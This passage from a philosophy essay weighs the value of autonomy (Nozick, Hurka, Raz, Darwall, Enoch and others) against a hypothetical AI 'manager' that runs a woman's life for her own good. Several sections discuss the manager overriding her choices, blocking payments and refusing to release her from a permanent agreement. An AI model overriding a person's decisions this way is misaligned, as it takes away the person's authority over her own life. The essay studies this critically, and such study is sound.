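Nozick gave a fuller explanation, which Wall adopts. He thought that there is no single correct ranking of the good things in life and no single best mix of them. A life full of music may be neither better nor worse than one full of travel. When Ruth chooses between them, she is giving her life a pattern of its own rather than discovering a right answer, and Nozick thought this was valuable. A manager that chose for her couldn't choose better. But this protects her only where no option is best, so the manager could leave her to choose between music and travel and still stop her from smoking.

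In "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987), Hurka bases the value of autonomy on agency, or making a difference to the world. Someone who picks one career out of ten is responsible both for following it and for not following the other nine. If only one career had been open to her, she would be responsible only for following it. The person with the choice has determined more about the world, and Hurka thinks this is good in itself. Under an overriding manager, Ruth still works as a nurse, but the manager is responsible for her not being a teacher or a baker.

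This has an awkward consequence if we simply count options. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2019) argues that five conditions should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, but that they can't all be true together. One condition is that freedom doesn't become more valuable when we add an option that every rational person would like less than the existing ones. If Ruth can already insure her house or leave it uninsured, she gains nothing worth having when a company offers her the same insurance at twice the price. Yet she is now responsible for not doing one more thing. Hurka's defenders could reply by counting only the options worth considering. Defenders of autonomy can also avoid the paradox by pointing out that it concerns the value of facing a particular set of options. Wall thinks autonomy lies in a pattern of living, and two people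 with the same options may live very differently.

Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, which she shapes through one decision after another. Enoch stresses the word "part", since much of everyone's life results from circumstances beyond their control. He also points out that autonomy comes in degrees. Ruth might make her own decisions about her marriage and let someone else make the decisions about her pension.

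But the comparison with authorship doesn't show that autonomy is valuable in itself. A ghostwriter may produce a better memoir than the subject would have written, and the subject may be happy with it. If we still wish she had written it herself, perhaps we just admire people who write their own books. Isaiah Berlin expressed a similar ideal in 1958, when he said he wanted to be someone "deciding, not being decided for". A desire theorist can agree that deciding for himself was good for Berlin, since he wanted it so much, without thinking that it is good for everyone.

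O'Shea's *Autonomy and Orthonomy* describes philosophers who think we should care more about orthonomy, or being governed by good reasons, than about governing ourselves. Even they would have grounds to object to the manager, because they want a person's own motives and deliberation to respond to reasons. When the manager blocks Ruth's payment for cigarettes because smoking is dangerous, she may go without them only because the payment failed. O'Shea argues that autonomy also depends on responding to reasons. If so, someone who has stopped weighing reasons has lost autonomy, even if her life looks sensible.

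### Can the two lives really be matched?

Constructing the two lives is harder than it seems. If the managed Ruth knows about the manager, she can't enjoy the thought of having made her own way, and we have to give her some other pleasure to compensate. If she doesn't know, she is mistaken about who runs her life, and anyone who thinks knowledge is good in itself will say she is worse off for that reason alone. We could offset this by giving the self-directed Ruth a mistake too, such as a lifelong false belief that her parents were happily married, but we can't tell whether the two mistakes are equally serious without already knowing how much it matters who runs one's life.

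Wall has a case that comes closer. Someone chooses what she thinks is the best of several options and later learns that it was the only one she had. Suppose Ruth spends a month deciding between her ward and a clinic and picks the ward, not knowing that the clinic has already hired someone else. She thinks about it just as she would have if both jobs had been open, and she ends up in the same job. Wall says that when she finds out, she will feel that her choice lacked something significant. Some people would, but others would shrug or regret only the wasted month. So a real alternative doesn't seem to add very much here, though losing one job offer is a small thing compared to having a manager run one's whole life.

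Achievement would also be hard for the manager to provide. Knutzen thinks that a mountain climb is worth less as an accomplishment if someone forced it on the climber, and that some valuable kinds of love also depend partly on freedom. Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* goes further and claims that no one can give us friendship, family, wisdom or creative work, because we have to strive for them ourselves. But if the manager only told Ruth whom to call on Sundays, the friendship would still depend on her own effort.

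If being managed makes Ruth's achievements worth less, then autonomy has more than instrumental value, because it makes an achievement better without causing more achievement. But we shouldn't count the same loss twice. Suppose her achievements would have been worth 20 units if she had been in charge, and being managed halves their value. To make the two lives equal in achievement value, we have to give the managed Ruth twice as many achievements. Anything we still think is missing from her life must be autonomy's own value.

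Knutzen's example of a gamer called Randy suggests that this remaining value may be small. Randy has talent and opportunities but spends his life on video games, which we are to suppose do nothing for his wellbeing. He is capable of choosing otherwise. Knutzen finds it hard to see how choosing this life freely makes it any better for Randy.

If Randy merely drifts from one game to the next, defenders of autonomy can answer that he has the capacity to direct his life but isn't exercising it. If gaming is what he values most, they disagree with each other. Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so he can accept Knutzen's verdict. Wall thinks people can realize autonomy even while pursuing something worthless, as long as it seems worthwhile to them. Since he also thinks realizing autonomy generally makes a life better in one respect, he apparently has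 to say that Randy's life has something good in it.

Knutzen nonetheless thinks something enormous would be lost in a world that funneled people into good lives and left them little to deliberate about or choose. He can consistently say this because he thinks deliberating, creating and taking an active part in one's life make up much of the human good. A manager that decided everything would take over these activities. On this view, Ruth loses a great deal if she stops doing these things, but she loses little merely because someone else has the final say.

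### How much weight does autonomy have?

Suppose we still prefer the self-directed life to the managed one when the two are equal in everything else. The hedonist will explain this preference away by saying that people value running their own lives because doing so has usually brought them pleasure. We are especially likely to be misled here, because in real life people who let others decide everything often end up with less of the other goods.

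Knutzen uses a test from Fred Feldman that shows how this could happen. In the test, parents look at their baby in her crib and want her life to go as well as possible for her. This helps us ignore what would merely make her life admirable. Knutzen thinks the parents should want her to be free, because freedom makes many other goods possible and they don't yet know what she will do with it. But in our comparison, they know she will have the same friendships, achievements and pleasures with or without a manager, so this reason no longer applies. They may still be right to choose freedom, but they need a different reason.

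If the two lives are otherwise equal, preferring the self-directed one shows only that autonomy has *some* value, since even a tiny difference would be enough to decide between them. To find out how much value it has, we have to improve the managed life until we no longer prefer the self-directed one. Suppose each life starts with 100 units of other goods. If the two seem equally good once the managed life has 103, we are treating autonomy as worth 3 units. If the managed life needs 130, we are treating it as worth 30.

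In the earlier example, the manager beat an adviser on the objective list only if autonomy was worth less than 4 units. The manager would be the better choice if autonomy were worth 3 units, but worse than no help at all if it were worth 30.

Few people could say with any confidence how much they would give up to direct their own lives. Someone may be sure that a self-directed life is better, all else being equal, without knowing whether she would give up ten years of good health for it. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* describes a woman who has had many relationships and jobs and is unhappy with how they all turned out. She knows of studies showing that people are significantly more satisfied with marriages and jobs that experts chose for them. Many of us in her position would still hesitate to let experts choose. But we might hesitate because we doubt that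 the studies apply to us, or because we are too proud to ask for help, so our hesitation is a poor measure of what autonomy is worth.

### The daughter and the broccoli

Darwall's objection to paternalism doesn't depend on any of these amounts. He imagines a middle-aged woman visiting her parents, who urge her to eat her broccoli despite her protests. When she was very small, they could properly have treated her protests only as information about her welfare, such as a sign that she would find eating it unpleasant. Now they have to treat her decision as settling the matter.

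Suppose the parents consider how much autonomy contributes to their daughter's wellbeing, compare that with the benefits of green vegetables, and conclude that she will be better off if they insist that she eat them. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong. But even if they were right, he says, they would have had "one or two thoughts too many". They owe it to her to respect her decision, and they shouldn't calculate whether doing so is good for her.

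Paternalists limit someone's freedom for her own good. Darwall credits Seana Shiffrin (2000) with identifying their most serious fault, which is that they substitute their judgment for hers and so fail to respect her as an equal. This explains how Ruth's brother wronged her by secretly steering her, even though he never stopped her from doing anything.

If the parents owe their daughter this respect, autonomy isn't just something to maximize. In Darwall's example, if you interfere with one person's autonomy, the sight of it will shock someone else out of interfering with a third person in the same way. One interference will happen whatever you do. You still have a reason not to interfere, because the first person has a claim against *you*. If interference were simply a bad thing to minimize, it wouldn't matter which one happened. For the same reason, a government can't justify imposing a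 manager on Ruth just by saying that her bossy relatives would otherwise run her life.

### Can an AI disrespect someone?

The parents in Darwall's example know that their daughter objects, and they think they know better. An AI manager, by contrast, may not be able to disrespect anyone. In Darwall's view, when you make a claim on someone, you address her as a free and rational agent who can act on the claim because she accepts your authority to make it. If an AI can't act on a claim for that reason, it can use Ruth's "no" only as information about her welfare, much as parents use a small child's protests. It would then be treating her like a child, but we couldn't blame it for failing to respect her.

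We can blame the people who deployed the AI manager. If Ruth's landlord installs a refrigerator that locks at nine o'clock, she complains to the landlord. If the government puts her under a manager, officials have decided that its judgment will replace hers, which seems to be just what Shiffrin objects to. The manager may conclude that Ruth in particular can't be trusted with money, although no human has ever thought so. But the officials agreed in advance to enforce whatever it concluded about her, which seems no more respectful than reaching the conclusion themselves.

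It may sometimes be hard to find anyone to blame. Suppose a company sells the system as an adviser, an insurer gives discounts to people who follow the system's advice, and a bank starts refusing loans to people who don't. None of them alone has taken over Ruth's life. If a wrong requires a wrongdoer, she may have less of a complaint against any of them than against one overbearing official, even if she ends up with less control.

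A more sophisticated AI might make the wrong worse. If a system could understand that the decision was Ruth's to make, and could act on that understanding, then it would be doing what the parents do when it overrode her. She would have a complaint against the system as well as against the people who deployed it. But if it told her "I respect your decision" before blocking her payment, that wouldn't be enough to show that it had this ability.

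### What is the right for?

A welfarist will reply that a right needs a purpose, and will ask what Ruth's right to decide protects if the manager improves everything that makes her life good. He can support the right as a policy where interference usually does more harm than good, but we are supposing that the manager makes Ruth's life better even after counting her resentment. If she insists on the right anyway, he will think she is following a rule in a case where the reason for it doesn't apply.

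Darwall would say that people's authority to run their own lives is part of their dignity as free and rational persons, and doesn't come from any further benefit. The point of the right is to respect that dignity. A similar case may make this more plausible. Suppose a man reads his friend's diary, puts it back where it was and never tells anyone. He has caused her no harm that a hedonist would recognize, but most people think he has wronged her. They may be unable to say what good her privacy did her on that occasion, and may not think they need to.

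The welfarist can answer that strict attitudes about diaries are useful, and that we carry them over to a rare case in which they do no good. This is another debunking explanation, and it is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think that only wellbeing matters. Arneson attacks the claim that the right is absolute, but a defender of the right doesn't have to make that claim.

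Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out a different argument against giving autonomy much weight. If algorithms are better than people at finding the actions that do the most good, the benefits to trillions of possible future people might far outweigh our concern for individual autonomy. But acting on this argument would mean interfering with Ruth for other people's sake, and we would have to justify that as we justify taxes or conscription.

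Since the claim to decide belongs to Ruth, she can presumably waive it. If Darwall's daughter asked her parents to nag her about vegetables, they would no longer disrespect her by doing so. The claim is therefore a much stronger objection to imposing a manager on people than to letting them choose one.

### Choosing the manager freely

Enoch thinks the word "autonomy" covers at least two values. A person has *sovereignty* when she has the final say over what happens in her life, and *non-alienation* when her life fits her deepest commitments. He imagines being on a diet to stay healthy for the people he loves, and then giving in to a dessert. He has sovereignty but lacks non-alienation, because eating the dessert conflicts with his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, his life fits his commitments better, but he has lost sovereignty.

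A manager that Ruth chose could greatly increase her non-alienation. If she cares most about her health and her friends, the managed life may reflect her values much better than the life she would have made for herself. Whether she loses sovereignty depends on whether she can overrule the manager.

Mikhail Valdman, in "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), argues that something like sovereignty has no value at all. Enoch replies in a footnote, challenging anyone who agrees with Valdman to watch a scene from the comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and deny that a hostess's autonomy is compromised. But Valdman could admit that it is compromised and still doubt that this kind of autonomy is worth having.

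Enoch argues that full autonomy also requires a connection between the two values. A skilled archer achieves less if she hits the target by luck than if she hits it because of her skill. Suppose Enoch keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting, and a cafeteria owner helps him by placing it away from eye level. He can still take the bacon, and leaving it fits his commitments, but the owner's plan is part of the explanation for why he left it. If he had resisted the bacon by himself, his choice would have fit his commitments *because* he was in control.

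This helps us see what happens when someone delegates freely. Suppose Ruth tells the manager to save a tenth of her pay every month. We can explain her saving by saying that she wants a comfortable retirement and arranged to get one. The connection seems intact, as it would be if Enoch had asked his son before dinner to keep the dessert away from him. But suppose she hands over everything. The agreement she signed at thirty-five does little to explain why she married this man, lost touch with that friend and moved to another city. We also have to say what information the manager had and what its goals were. The "algorithmic outsourcing" that Danaher describes in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* can therefore leave a person's autonomy almost untouched or almost gone, depending on how much she outsources.

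### Revocable and permanent delegation

If Ruth can take her decisions back whenever she likes, she keeps the final say even while she isn't using it. Walker (2020) argues that writers on medical ethics focus too much on the act of choosing, and that sometimes having the option is what matters. For example, a patient who tells her surgeon to pick the operation is in a different position from one who was never asked, though neither picks it herself. We are supposing that Ruth's manager always succeeds, so she doesn't need the option of leaving as insurance against bad management. If the option is still good for her, this must be because sovereignty matters or, as a hedonist would say, because she likes knowing she could leave.

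Ruth's freedom to dismiss the manager may not preserve much else if she never uses it. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. She is glad and proud to serve him, and nobody is violating her rights. Knutzen reports that philosophers disagree about whether she is autonomous. On Gerald Dworkin's view she can be, because she freely chooses to defer. Others think her deference is a defect in her autonomy even though nobody imposed it. Ruth could become like this wife after ten years with the manager. If she had stopped forming values of her own, the manager would also have less and less information to use in giving her a life that fit them.

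Permanent delegation takes away the final say as well. Wall thinks binding commitments must leave people enough options to keep leading autonomous lives, as an equal marriage usually does. By this standard, Ruth could lock up her savings until she was seventy, but she couldn't give away all her future decisions about work, friends and where to live. Mill similarly thought the law shouldn't enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free not to be free.

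Temporary delegation is easier to defend, even if Ruth can't revoke it for a while. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas until they had sailed past the Sirens. He gave up control briefly so that he could finish the voyage he wanted to make. A manager that spent a month ignoring Ruth's requests for cigarettes would be acting like his crew. A manager she could never dismiss would be like a crew that kept Ulysses tied up after he got home.

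Suppose Ruth signs a permanent agreement, and at fifty she wants her decisions back. If she had made a promise to her husband or her employer, she might owe it to them to keep it, since they would have relied on it. But nobody relied on this agreement, which was only for her own benefit, so it is hard to see whom she would let down by ending it. The manager may correctly predict that she will be lonelier and less healthy without it. If only her wellbeing counts, the manager should refuse to let her go. On Darwall's view, it should do as she asks, because the claim to decide belongs to her as she is now, at fifty.
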